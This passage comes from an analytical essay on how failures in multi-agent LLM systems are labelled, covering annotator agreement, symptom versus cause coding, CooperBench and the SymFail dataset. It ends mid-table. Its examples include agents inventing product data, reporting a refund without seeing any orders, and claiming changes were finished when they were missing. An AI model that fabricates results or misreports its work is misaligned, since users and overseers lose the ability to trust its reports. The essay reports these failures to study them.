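where $N$ and $S$ stand for the two mistakes and $\vee$ means "or". Correcting the North leaves the South wrong, and correcting the South leaves the North wrong. Neither correction saves the run, so $\mathcal{C}(\tau)$ is empty and there is no earliest member to choose. By the definition, this run failed without a decisive error.

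An annotator who must name one agent and one step will still choose something, probably step 3. The label then no longer fits its definition, and a developer who trusts it will fix the North agent and see the same failure.

Chen and colleagues' definition selects step 3 if no later agent can change the North figure, because failure then becomes inevitable at that step. Every failed run has such a step, since no chance to recover remains after the last one. But correcting the selected step may not make the run succeed. The definition requires only that some successful continuation existed before that step, and in this run success would also have needed a different South agent. The Who&When definition guarantees that the correction works, but not that a decisive error exists.

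Jarmak's test differs again because it is applied to the path seen in the trace. If the North figure were corrected, the report would still be wrong, but it could no longer be wrong because of that figure. So the North error counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the South error. That matches the ordinary view that both agents made a mistake that spoiled the report, but it means calling an error a cause even when removing it would not fix the report.

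The account of causation by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl can handle such cases by asking whether a fault would matter if something else were different too. If the South were already right, the North error would decide the outcome, so both errors count as causes. *CausalFlow* (2026) is inspired by that account but scores steps by replacing one at a time and rerunning everything after it. A step gets a full score if at least one replacement turns failure into success. If the South agent repeats its mistake in every rerun, the North step scores zero.

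If the South agent happens to get it right on the second attempt, however, the North error looks decisive. The label then depends on whether the later steps are left unchanged or rerun. *When Failures Propagate* compares these two kinds of test. On faults in the second retrieval round, the test that left the later evidence unchanged found the right round in 59% of cases, and the test that reran the later rounds found it in 14%. The sample was too small to say which is better in general.

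Nobody seems to know how often a run contains several faults that would each be enough to make it fail. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited the plans or instructions at suspected points of failure in Magentic-One runs, then resumed the runs. This rescued 18% of the failed attempts on one set of tasks and 28% on another. Some of the remaining failures could be due to several such faults, but they could also be due to a wrong diagnosis or an edit that was too weak. Some occurred because an agent lacked an ability, such as searching within a page, and no rewritten instruction would have fixed that.

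### How well annotators agree on the step

Studies that ask for one label have reported fairly good agreement, although they measure different things.

| Annotators | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Responsible agent and decisive step, before discussion | About 20% initial disagreement |
| Chen and colleagues | Responsible agent | α = 0.72 |
| Chen and colleagues | Decisive step | α = 0.64 |
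| Barke and colleagues | Critical failure in 30 runs | Mean κ = 0.89 |

Krippendorff's α is interpreted like κ but can handle more than two annotators. Chen and colleagues measured it on the first round of labels, before their three annotators discussed uncertain cases. They describe dividing the runs evenly among the annotators, so it isn't clear how many runs had more than one independent label. The lower value for the step is to be expected, because two people can easily agree that WebSurfer was at fault and disagree about which of its nine failed searches was decisive.

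The κ of 0.89 probably overstates agreement on the step. Barke and colleagues say in their introduction that it covers both the step and the category, but when they explain the measurement, they describe agreement on the taxonomy. Some of the 30 runs also came from the cloud-incident system, whose runs have a median of three steps, so annotators had little room to disagree about where things went wrong.

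Agreement among annotators before discussion matters more here than the final labels, which are unanimous by design. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When runs on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and judged that 14 had uncertain labels. In seven of those 14 runs, they found no clear error at the step labeled as the mistake.

Nine of the 14 contained several separate attempts at the task. The system made a plan, got stuck, made a new plan and tried something else, with a new mistake each time. In one run, the first of four attempts scrolled through a website in search of a page and the second used the site's calendar. Success in any attempt would probably have ended the run, so each attempt can have its own decisive error. In five runs, the trouble lay between two agents. The Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click on a control that didn't exist, and WebSurfer clicked on an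 unrelated one without reporting the problem. (The counts add up to 21, so some of the 14 runs were uncertain for more than one reason.)

Uncertain labels also affect what researchers conclude about automated tools. According to Jarmak, the best method in the original Who&When tests found the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the benchmark's step in 7% of the runs with uncertain labels and 53% of the others, while GPT-4o matched it in 24% and 44%. The groups are small, and Ma and colleagues began to suspect the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, so they may have focused on runs the models had "failed". Even so, GPT-5 missed the benchmark's step in about half of the runs whose labels were not in doubt.

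### Several valid answers for one run

Ma and colleagues conclude that it is often wrong to look for a single responsible step, because separate interventions can each repair the same run. They split each run into its attempts and propose one suspected error per attempt. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also doesn't assume one responsible step for runs with several causes, and evaluates how well a method ranks the candidates.

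For the MP-Bench benchmark, In and colleagues had three experts mark every harmful step in 289 runs. They argue that a benchmark with one correct answer penalises a model for choosing a step that a competent engineer might also choose, so MP-Bench scores a model on how closely it matches the experts' ranking. On the shorter runs, which average eight steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for random guessing.

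In and colleagues infer that models are good at finding failures and that earlier benchmarks obscured this. Their results don't support a claim that strong, because a model can do well on their measure without choosing a single step, and a ranking score of 0.79 isn't comparable with identifying the exact step 14.2% of the time. The split in Ma and colleagues' figures suggests that disputed labels explain part of the earlier poor results and the difficulty of the task explains the rest.

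Defenders of one label per run argue that experts disagree partly because they see too little. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of its runs for that reason. When they gave models complete traces, average accuracy at identifying the decisive step rose from 17% to 30%. Defenders also argue that annotators need a shared rule. In and colleagues' experts had none, whereas Barke and colleagues' annotators worked from common definitions and a checklist. But a shared rule can produce agreement simply by fixing how ties are broken.

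The most ambitious reply is to build failed runs whose cause is known. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark by several of the Who&When researchers, starts from successful runs. The researchers replay a run exactly up to some step, insert one error and let the system continue. They keep only the runs that then fail, according to *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model on part of this data. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known agent, step and type of error.

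Inserting an error into a successful run answers the objection about sufficient faults, since the original run contained no fault sufficient to make it fail, but a tie-break is still needed. If a later reviewer missed an inserted error they could have caught, correcting the reviewer would also have prevented the failure, and under Chen and colleagues' rule the failure would be attributed to the reviewer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that the benchmark doesn't report how closely its replays match the original runs. A method that learns to find one inserted error in an otherwise sound run may also do worse on ordinary failures, which have no successful original and often have several faults.

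Jarmak replies that an annotator who can't separate the plausible causes should record the run as unresolved and name the missing observation that would have settled it. The trace for the North and South report is complete, so an accurate table would also need a row for runs that have two causes and no single root cause.

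## The case for coding causes, symptoms and locations separately

Some researchers record every failure mode in a run and others name one root cause, but both groups choose labels from a single list. A third group argues that the list itself is the problem, because it mixes labels for what visibly went wrong, where in the system it happened, and why.

MAST's 14 modes mix causes, symptoms and locations. Step repetition (1.3) is a symptom visible in a trace, but its heading, "Specification", suggests a cause. The verification modes concern one stage of the work, whatever the reason for the lapse. When an agent repeats a step after a conversation reset, one annotator may mark the repetition and another the reset, even though they agree on what happened.

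With a separate column, or axis, for each question, the sales report would look like this:

| Question | Entry for the sales report |
|---|---|
| What was visibly wrong? | The total was $500,000 instead of $460,000 |
| Where did agents go wrong? | In the planner's message, the analyst's calculation and the reviewer's check |
| Why did the run fail? | Because of the planner, the analyst or the reviewer, depending on the tie-break |

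An annotator who blames the earliest mistake and one who blames the last would fill in the first two rows the same way. SymFail, the set of 536 failures that researchers coded under more than one rule, partly follows this scheme. It records a set of categories, a primary category and a location for each failure.

### Symptoms and causes in CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates symptoms from causes for a benchmark of 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents add one feature each to the same code base. They work on separate copies, can message each other, and succeed only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features.

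The researchers developed a list of ten symptoms by reading failed runs. GPT-5 then assigned each failed run from all five models they had tested a primary symptom and any secondary ones, with short excerpts as evidence.

| Symptom | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | Both agents write the same functionality | 33.2% |
| Divergent architecture | The agents make incompatible design decisions | 29.7% |
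| Repetition | Status messages add little new information | 14.7% |
| Unresponsiveness | An agent doesn't answer a direct question | 8.7% |
| Unverifiable claims | An agent reports a change that its partner can't check | 4.3% |
| Broken commitment | A change that an agent reported as finished is missing | 3.7% |
| Dependency access | Nobody warns that the merged parts will depend on each other badly | 1.7% |
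| Placeholder misuse | An agent applies an agreed integration point differently | 1.5% |
| Parameter flow | An agent builds against an outdated interface | 1.3% |
| Timing dependency | The agents agree on an order that the merged code doesn't keep | 1.1% |

The shares add up to 99.9%, as they would if the researchers had counted only primary symptoms or had divided by the total number of labels. Neither method gives the share of runs that had each symptom. Calculating that would require the secondary labels, which the table doesn't list separately.

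To check the labels, human experts independently coded 50 randomly chosen runs with the same rubric and matched GPT-5 on 48 of them (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 99%). Two annotators who picked primary symptoms at random in the published proportions would agree about 23% of the time, so if the match concerned primary symptoms, κ would be roughly 0.95. But the check provides little evidence about the four rarest symptoms, because together they would account for only about three of the 50 runs.

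Khatua and colleagues coded causes by hand because they judged that causes need deeper interpretation than a model could reliably provide. They read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes. In 42% of the runs, an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code wouldn't exist (expectation). In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised (commitment), and in 26%, the agents failed to exchange information or decisions (communication). With only 50 runs, the 95% intervals are about 29–56% for expectation and 16–40% for communication, so the order of the three is uncertain.

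The two sets of figures show what a single list would lose. Khatua and colleagues associate commitment failures with unverifiable claims and broken promises, but those two symptoms account for only 8% of symptoms, while commitment failures account for 32% of causes. Unless the 50 runs were very unrepresentative, most runs with a commitment failure must have had some other primary symptom, probably overlapping work or clashing designs. A developer who saw only the symptom table would therefore underestimate how much commitment failures matter.

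### When a bug counts as a coordination failure

Under CooperBench's rubric, an annotator can call something a coordination failure only with explicit evidence from the conversation. If the only evidence is in the code or the error messages, the run counts as an implementation failure, meaning that one agent wrote incomplete or faulty code. This rule affects the counts more than the choice of symptoms does.

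One of the benchmark's runs shows why the conversation matters. Two agents each had to add an option to the same function in Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. One option controlled whether grouping was case-sensitive, and its default had to be "no". The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. The first agent mentioned the correct default. The second wrote both options into its own copy to avoid a merge conflict, then gave the opposite default in a status message, and neither agent noticed. The wrong default looks like any other bug in the code, and only the messages show that one agent knew the right value and the other had the chance to learn it.

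The evidence rule keeps coders from treating every broken merge as a breakdown in teamwork. It also puts many runs in a different category. Suppose 100 runs fail. In 50, the messages contain a broken promise, an ignored warning or something similar. In another 30, the two agents' code clashes but the messages have no bearing on the clash. In the last 20, one agent's code is wrong. Under the evidence rule, coordination accounts for 50% of the failures. If a clash in the code were enough, it would account for 80%.

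The shares within the coordination category would change too. Suppose that 30 of the first 50 runs, or 60% of coordination failures, have work overlap or divergent architecture as their primary symptom. Nearly all of the 30 clashes would fall under the same two headings, so counting them would raise the figure to about 75% (60 of 80). The published table has no row for implementation failures, which suggests that its percentages cover only the failures that passed the evidence test.

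The rule also makes the result depend on how much the agents talk. The five models averaged between 1.1 and 15.5 turns per conversation, and annotators have little to quote when a model sends few messages. When Khatua and colleagues removed the message tool, the agents failed about as often as they did with it. On average, 17.6% of tasks ended in a successful merge without messages and 17.1% with them. Under a strict reading of the rule, however, none of the failures without messages could be a coordination failure.

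Khatua and colleagues don't always read the rule strictly. They treat silence as the evidence in their example of the "dependency access" symptom, a run in which the agents sent no messages. That is reasonable, since failing to talk is a way of failing to coordinate. But if silence counts there, it could also count in any of the 30 hypothetical clashes, so two careful annotators with the same rubric could report 50% and 80%.

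Later work on the same benchmark avoids the problem by comparing how agents do alone and in pairs. In the version for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, Khatua and colleagues looked at task pairs in which each agent could build its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed about half of these tasks as a pair. Some of those failures will be chance lapses, because an agent that succeeds once may not succeed again, but lapses alone are unlikely to explain a rate that high. The comparison separates coding ability from coordination without anyone having to interpret a conversation.

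A report from the benchmark's site, CooperBench (2026), sorts failures by the state of the finished code. In one set-up, a lead agent combined the team's work, and 87% of the remaining failures were broken patches, which the report attributes to partial or faulty integration. In another, the agents could pull each other's changes directly, and 32% of pairs ended up with identical patches that contained only one of the two features. The report concludes that integration, not implementation, is the bottleneck. Under the earlier rubric, a broken patch without a revealing message would have counted as an implementation failure. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and set-ups differ, but a reader who compared the percentages without knowing the evidence rules would think they did.

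### Fault types, symptoms and root causes in agent software

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, went further and assigned every fault one fault type, one symptom and one root cause. They sampled 385 of 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents, keeping frameworks, libraries, tools and applications in the same proportions as in the full collection. The 34 fault types fall into 14 categories and four broad parts of a system, so fault type mostly records location. There are 12 categories of symptom and 12 of cause.

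One of their examples comes from Letta, a framework for agents with long-term memory. An agent failed to start because it couldn't find a template file. The symptom was a file error, but the cause was a wrong path in the language model's settings, so the fault type is model configuration. With a single list of categories, an annotator would have to choose between the file system, where the developer first noticed the problem, and the configuration, where the developer would fix it.

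The most common symptoms were data and validation errors (22.7%) and errors that stopped a running workflow (19.3%). The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and "dependency drift" (21.9%), in which an outside library changes and the agent software no longer works with it. Shah and colleagues then looked for pairs of labels that occur together. For links from symptom to cause, they report confidence, the share of faults with a given symptom that had a given cause. Lift is the confidence divided by that cause's share of all faults.

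| Symptom | Linked root cause | Faults with both | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation errors | Dependency drift | 26 | 93% | 4.2 |
| Build errors | Dependency drift | 18 | 56% | 2.6 |
| Agent behaviour anomalies | State management complexity | 12 | 50% | 3.5 |
| LLM interaction errors | Model interface instability | 10 | 45% | 3.9 |
| Unhandled exceptions | Error propagation failures | 19 | 42% | 5.3 |

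The last row has the lowest confidence and the highest lift. Most unhandled exceptions have a cause other than poor error propagation, but that cause is about five times as likely as usual when one occurs. A single cause can also produce different symptoms. Dependency drift produced installation errors in 26 cases, build errors in 18 and other symptoms in the remaining 35. Counts of symptoms therefore can't replace counts of causes, or vice versa.

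Some of the links are less informative than they look. Shah and colleagues also report that 77% of interface rendering defects produced interface errors, which is nearly true by definition. The similar names "exception handling failure", "unhandled exception" and "error propagation failure" appear on three different axes. With separate axes, coders don't have to choose between two names for one event in the same list, but the duplication can reappear as a strong correlation between columns.

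The causal labels in this study have better support than most, because each fault has a merged fix showing which change the project accepted, evidence that annotators of a failed run rarely have. However, the faults are mostly defects in ordinary code. Only 24 had abnormal agent behaviour as their symptom, and the category for coordination between parallel processes had six. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 84% said the taxonomy reflected their experience, but several said it lacked failures in how agents delegate work and interpret one another's messages, the failures MAST concentrates on.

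The percentages here also have a different denominator from the one a reader would assume. The sample has 385 faults, but the fault-type categories add up to 370, the symptoms to 352 and the causes to 361, and Shah and colleagues calculated the percentages from these smaller totals. With 385 as the denominator, mismatched data formats would fall only slightly, from 28.0% to 26.2%.

### One underlying cause and every condition on the certificate

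Death statistics have combined a single cause with a fuller record for decades. A doctor lists the conditions that contributed to a death, often several, on a certificate, and a coder selects one as the underlying cause for the main tables. Te Whatu Ora, New Zealand's health agency, quotes the World Health Organization's definition of the underlying cause as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". If lung cancer leads to a fatal complication, for example, the tables show lung cancer. For deaths from accidents or violence, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury.

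This is an earliest-cause rule, much like the one Jarmak proposes for coding agents. According to WHO's *Cause of death*, the World Health Assembly adopted rules for selecting a single cause to standardize the data. The rule also keeps some symptoms from being recorded as causes. INED, the French institute for demographic research, says one of the most common certification errors is giving the mode of death, such as cardiac arrest, as the cause.

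According to WHO (2012), electronic coding systems require a code for every condition on a death certificate in addition to the underlying cause, so statisticians can count both underlying causes and all recorded conditions from the same documents.

Diabetes was the underlying cause of about 5,100 Australian deaths in 2020 and contributed to a further 12,300, according to official figures in Scimex's *Every 8 minutes, an Aussie is diagnosed with diabetes*. Counting both groups gives about 17,400 deaths, 3.4 times the number counted by underlying cause alone. The broader count was 19,300 in 2021, adding the figures for men and women in *Diabetes deaths*, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). The AIHW's *Indicator 3.14 Deaths from diabetes* explains that the institute examines both counts because death certificates rarely give diabetes as the underlying cause.

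Both figures are valid because the first estimates how many deaths began with diabetes, and the second estimates how many deaths diabetes played any part in. The same distinction affects which disease seems most important. Dementia was Australia's leading cause of death in 2024, but AIHW also reports that coronary heart disease was involved in almost one death in five.

The broader counts can't be added up across diseases to get total deaths, because one death can count under several diseases. Run prevalences add up to more than 100% for the same reason. Accident researchers accept this overlap as normal. Many of them use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which grew out of US military aviation and has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and organizational influences. Investigators mark every category that contributed to an accident,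 and the studies report the percentage of accidents with each one. If a tired pilot makes an error under lax supervision, the accident counts in three categories, so the percentages add up to well over 100%.

### The cost of more columns

Three labels take more work than one, especially if each needs a person to read a long trace, but a model or automated tests can do some of the labeling. Khatua and colleagues used a model to label symptoms in every failed run and read only 50 runs for causes. Identifying the location can take even less work. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) ran separate tests for each feature. On tasks with closely linked features, the most common failure specific to teams was that the second agent built on the first agent's code and broke it, so only the second feature worked. The tests detected this without any annotators.

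Separate columns also spread the data more thinly. Shah and colleagues' 14 fault categories, 12 symptoms and 12 causes have 2,016 possible combinations, but they had only 385 faults. Half of the ten strongest links they report (five from fault type to symptom and five from symptom to cause) rest on 12 faults or fewer. Studying how the axes relate takes many more runs than estimating a percentage for each column.

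The more serious objection is that the causal column has every problem of root-cause coding. Doctors also have trouble choosing an underlying cause of death, even with a written definition and a long tradition. In *US Deaths from Diabetes Significantly Underestimated*, Chedekel reports that researchers describe the choice of diabetes as the underlying cause as "highly variable" when a death certificate also mentions heart disease.

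Classification systems with agreed rules can still draw category boundaries in different places. *Comparing Diabetes Mellitus Mortality Estimates from CDC WONDER Death Certificate Data* (Minhas, Virani and colleagues) compares two sources for US deaths in 2021. National death-certificate data gave 103,153 deaths with diabetes as the underlying cause, while the Global Burden of Disease study gave 73,927. Most of the gap comes from diabetes with kidney complications, which the Global Burden of Disease study files under kidney disease. Without those deaths, the certificate figure is 72,619. From 1999 to 2021, the death rate from diabetes rose by 20% in one source and fell by 19% in the other. MAST's published shares also depend on where its category boundaries are drawn.

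Defenders of separate axes can reply that such disputes affect only one column. If two coders disagree about whether diabetes or heart disease came first, the certificate still mentions both, so the number of certificates mentioning each condition doesn't change. Similarly, an annotator who can't tell why a run failed can leave the cause blank and still record the symptom and the location, whereas with a single list the annotator has to guess or discard the run. But the fuller record still has errors. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, diabetes appears on the death certificates of only about 40% of people who had it. Counting every listed condition removes the effect of the coder's choice of a single cause, but it can't recover conditions the doctor left out, and traces can be incomplete too.

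The reply also doesn't help a developer who mainly wants the third column. Symptoms and locations can narrow the search for a cause, but how far depends on the kind of failure. In Shah and colleagues' data, dependency drift accounted for 93% of installation failures. For abnormal agent behaviour, which is closest to what MAST describes, the most strongly linked cause accounted for 12 of 24 cases, so a developer who started with that cause would have been wrong half the time.

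## The same 536 failures coded two ways

The SymFail dataset can be used to measure how much it matters whether real failures get one label or several. Its annotators gave every failed run all the categories that applied, picked one as primary, and marked a location. Luan and colleagues released it in August 2026 with *Repair or Resample?*, mainly to test ways of repairing failed runs.

The frameworks AG2, Magentic-One and CrewAI each ran the same 200 web tasks once, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. CrewAI assigns agents fixed roles in a set workflow. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, in roughly equal numbers for each framework.

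Most of the tasks (167) come from WebArena-Verified Hard. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* describes it as 258 difficult tasks selected from 812, on sites that include an online shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab, a service for hosting code. The other 33 come from AssistantBench, whose questions require research on the web. One of these questions is which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15.

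### Four categories from six failure modes

The researchers built four categories from six of MAST's 14 modes.

| Category | What the trace shows | MAST modes it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Task-constraint violation | An agent's behavior conflicts with an explicit requirement | 1.1 Disobey task specification |
| C2: Repeated or stalled progress | Agents repeat themselves while the task remains unfinished | 1.3 Step repetition, 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions |
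| C3: Unresolved runtime condition | Agents leave an error, a missing page or a similar problem unresolved | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification, 2.3 Task derailment, plus execution and context failures |
| C4: Plan–action–outcome inconsistency | A stated plan or claim conflicts with what an agent did or what happened | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch |

Three annotators independently annotated each run. They located the failure at the earliest step with an error that someone could act on and that the trace connects to the failure. A fourth annotator then read the trace and all three annotations and wrote the final version, and could overrule the first three even when they all agreed.

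If the chosen step had several symptoms, the annotators recorded several categories. A SymFail set is therefore narrower than a set of MAST answers, which covers the whole run, and much of the overlap probably comes from single events that can be described in more than one way. In one CrewAI run, the task was to list the products and prices in a shop's most recent completed order. An agent listed "Product B" at $9.99 and "Product A" at $19.99, then said it would need to open the administration page to get the actual data. The annotators' primary category was C4, because the answer contradicts the agent's own statement of what it still had to do. C1 would also be reasonable, since the task asked for real products.

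The primary category is the one with the best evidence at the chosen step. Luan and colleagues don't treat it as a unique root cause, and they gave annotators no order of priority among the four. Each run still counts once, as in root-cause coding.

### Both sets of percentages

| Category | Runs where it is primary | Primary share | Runs with the label | Run prevalence | Label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
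| C1: Constraint violation | 125 | 23.3% | 439 | 81.9% | 29.6% |
| C2: Stalled progress | 69 | 12.9% | 288 | 53.7% | 19.4% |
| C3: Unresolved condition | 203 | 37.9% | 289 | 53.9% | 19.5% |
| C4: Inconsistency | 139 | 25.9% | 466 | 86.9% | 31.4% |
| Total | 536 | 100% | 1,482 | 276% | 100% |

The runs average 2.77 of four possible labels. C3 is the most common primary category but only third by run prevalence and label share, while C4 moves from second to first. C2 comes last under every rule, though in the full sets it is only one run behind C3, a gap too small to mean anything. Jarmak warns that when each task has only one run, categories with similar frequencies may swap places if someone repeats the experiment.

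Primary shares and label shares each sum to 100%, so readers could easily mistake one for the other and think that C3 had fallen from 38% to 19.5%.

C3 is the most common primary category but only the third most common when all labels are counted, because it is usually primary when it occurs and the other categories usually aren't. It is primary in 203 of its 289 appearances (70%), compared with 125 of 439 for C1 (28%), 139 of 466 for C4 (30%) and 69 of 288 for C2 (24%). C1 is missing from only 97 runs and C4 from only 70, so at least 369 runs (69%) have both, and at most one of the two can be primary in each. At least 133 of the 203 runs with C3 as the primary category also have a C4 label.

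One likely reason is that a failed request leaves an explicit error message, often early in the trace, and the annotators were looking for the earliest actionable step and the best-supported category. In one AG2 run, the task was to find the refund due on orders canceled in February 2023. The shop's address was still a placeholder, so the first request failed as invalid, and a second with "https://" in front failed too. The system then answered 58.99 instead of the correct 406.53. The annotators chose the first failed request as the location and C3 as the primary category. But the system also reported a refund without seeing any orders, which fits the definition of C4.

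A developer who went by the primary categories would start with failed requests, while one who went by prevalence would start with agents whose answers contradict their evidence. The better fix for the refund run depends on whether the system would have made up an answer even with a working address, and neither count shows that.

### The same counts under MAST's headings

C1 and C2 come from MAST's specification category, and C3 and C4 come from its inter-agent misalignment category. Luan and colleagues don't combine their counts this way, so the next table is a recalculation from their figures.

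| MAST category | Primary share | Label share | Run prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification (C1 and C2) | 36% (194 runs) | 49% (727 labels) | 82–100% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (C3 and C4) | 64% (342 runs) | 51% (755 labels) | 87–100% |

The prevalences are ranges because the published totals don't include the number of runs with both C1 and C2, or with both C3 and C4. A group must occur in at least as many runs as its more common member and could occur in every run.

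Misalignment is the primary category for almost twice as many failures as specification. The two have nearly equal shares of the labels, and each appears in more than four runs in five. A paper could accurately report any of these results, but "64% of failures are mainly misalignment" would lead to very different priorities from "misalignment and specification are about equally common".

But the 64% doesn't mean agents misunderstood one another in 64% of runs. The researchers widened C3 beyond the two MAST modes it comes from, and in the refund run the trouble began with an address no agent could have guessed. Even C4 doesn't require a second agent. If C3 is counted separately, specification leads misalignment by 194 runs to 139 among primary categories and by 727 labels to 466 overall.

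C3 may also partly measure how the researchers set up the test. The agent that invented Products A and B also referred to the administration page by an unfilled placeholder, so two of the four example runs that Luan and colleagues publish have this problem. According to ServiceNow, 111 of the 258 hard tasks use only the shop or its administration pages. The examples don't show how many runs lacked an address, but if many did, some of the 203 runs with C3 as their primary category may have had no realistic chance of success.

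### Agreement on one label and on several

*Repair or Resample?* measures agreement with Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for three or more annotators that averages agreement over every pair of annotators. With three annotators, a run scores 1 if all three agree, 1/3 if only two do, and 0 if all three differ.

| What the annotators had to decide | κ (95% interval) | Pairs in agreement | Runs with all three in agreement |
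|---|---|---|---|
| Primary category | 0.62 (0.55–0.69) | 90% | 86% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.57 (0.54–0.61) | 65% | 52% |
| Whether C1 applies | 0.70 (0.62–0.77) | 94% | 91% |
| Whether C2 applies | 0.37 (0.31–0.44) | 79% | 69% |
| Whether C3 applies | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 86% | 79% |
| Whether C4 applies | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) | 88% | 83% |

The annotators agreed slightly better on one label (κ = 0.62) than on several (κ = 0.57), but the two intervals overlap. On Landis and Koch's popular scale for interpreting κ, 0.62 is "substantial" agreement and 0.57 only "moderate". Moons and Vandervieren (2025) point out in *Measuring agreement among several raters* that Landis and Koch based the scale on personal experience, and that it takes no account of the number of annotators or categories.

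The comparison is also unfair to the full sets. Fleiss' κ requires exactly one answer per item, so the researchers treated each combination of categories as a separate answer. If one annotator marks C1, C3 and C4 and another marks C1 and C4, they count as disagreeing completely, although they gave the same answer on three of the four categories. Moons and Vandervieren propose a version of κ that gives credit for partial matches:

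$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_c (P_{o,c} - P_{e,c})}{\sum_c (1 - P_{e,c})},$$

where $P_{o,c}$ and $P_{e,c}$ are the observed and chance agreement on whether category $c$ applies. With the figures in the table, this comes to 0.62, the same as for the primary category.

Raw agreement can also mislead. Pairs of annotators agreed more often on C1 than on C3 (94% against 86%), yet κ is slightly lower for C1. Annotators' answers on C1 were so lopsided that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, compared with 51% for C3. When nearly every run has a category, a few disagreements about it can lower κ a great deal, which Moons and Vandervieren call the prevalence paradox.

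A bigger problem is that the κ for the primary category doesn't fit the other published numbers. If 90% of pairs agreed and κ was 0.62, chance alone would have to produce 73% agreement. With four categories, that is possible only if at least 84% of the first-round primary labels went to a single category. In the final version, the largest category has 38%. The fourth annotator changed many labels, but the reported counts of matches between the final and first-round labels show that no category could have had more than 79% of the first-round labels.

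If the first-round labels had the same proportions as the final ones, 90% agreement would give a κ of about 0.86, which would mean the annotators were much more consistent about the primary category than about the full set. But the mistake could be in the agreement rate, and then that advantage might disappear. Luan and colleagues have released the first-round annotations, so someone could recalculate both figures. Until then, SymFail doesn't show which coding is more reliable.

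### The fourth annotator and C2

In 423 of the 536 runs (79%), the final set contained exactly the categories that at least one of the three annotators had marked. A category that only one annotator had marked was therefore usually kept, which probably made the prevalences higher than if at least two had been required.

In the other 113 runs (21%), the fourth annotator changed this combined set, adding 123 labels that nobody had proposed and removing 69, including 16 C1 labels that all three annotators had agreed on. Of the added labels, 86 were for C2, so about 30% of the 288 C2 labels come from the fourth annotator alone. Without them, the prevalence of C2 would be 38% instead of 54%, and C2 would no longer be nearly tied with C3.

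The fourth annotator, who studied the whole trace and saw the other three annotators' reasoning, may well be right more often than any of them. But nobody compared the final labels, including the primary categories, with those of a second annotator who had the same information. The κ values measure agreement in the first round, while the percentages in both codings reflect the fourth annotator's decisions. In 100 runs, the final combination of categories, primary category and location matched none of the three original annotations.

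C2 has the lowest agreement because people disagree about when repetition becomes a fault. Under the researchers' rule, C2 applies only if agents repeat themselves after the trace shows that their plan can't work. One justified retry isn't enough, nor is a retry with new information. An unresolved problem without repetition belongs in C3. In one C2 run, the system opened Stephen King's Wikipedia page, asked Wikipedia for coordinates, received none, and opened the same page again. The second request in the refund run used a changed address, so it looks more like a retry with new information.

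Luan and colleagues say that low agreement on C2 motivated this rule, which suggests that the three annotators worked without it, or at least without its final wording. Jarmak points out that revising a category's definition invalidates the agreement measured under the old one. Agreement under the new rule may therefore be higher than 0.37, but nobody has measured it. The C2 labels also increased in the final version, which is slightly odd because a stricter definition of repetition would normally reduce them.

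The annotators agreed more on where a failure began than on the full set of categories. All three chose the same step in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%. That supports recording the location separately, because it remains usable when people disagree about the categories. But in 71% of the runs, only two or three recorded steps came before the chosen one, so annotators had fewer plausible candidates than they would in a long Magentic-One trace with nine failed searches.

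### What SymFail leaves out

SymFail has no category for verification. Luan and colleagues say they kept the four most prevalent patterns in MAST's analysis, but that is hard to reconcile with the third version of the MAST paper, where the three verification modes have 23.5% of the labels. The two modes behind C3 have at most 18.3%, the share left in the misalignment category after subtracting reasoning-action mismatch and information withholding.

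This omission affects both codings. A reviewer who approves a wrong answer can get a label only if the lapse also fits one of C1 to C4, so the percentages don't measure how often checks failed. A fifth category for failed checks might have had a high run prevalence, since all of these runs failed without an agent preventing it. Its primary share would probably have been low, as it would be under any rule that favors the earliest fault. SymFail may therefore understate how much the two codings can differ.

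All the runs are web tasks with one model, and 89% of the attempts failed. The researchers acknowledge that other models and kinds of task could give different results. A stronger model might resolve more of the failed requests, or at least admit that it couldn't get the data, which could change the number of labels per run and the category annotators choose as primary.

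## Whether a label marks a cause: successful runs and repairs

SymFail contains only failed runs, so it can't show whether the same labels also appear in successful ones. If a label marks a cause of failure, it should be rarer in successful runs, and fixing the problem it identifies should turn some failures into successes.

### Successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a model labeled runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT without knowing which had succeeded. The table gives the share of runs with each of seven failure modes and the average number of labels across all 14 modes.

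| Failure mode | ChatDev, successes | ChatDev, failures | MetaGPT, successes | MetaGPT, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 20% | 25% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
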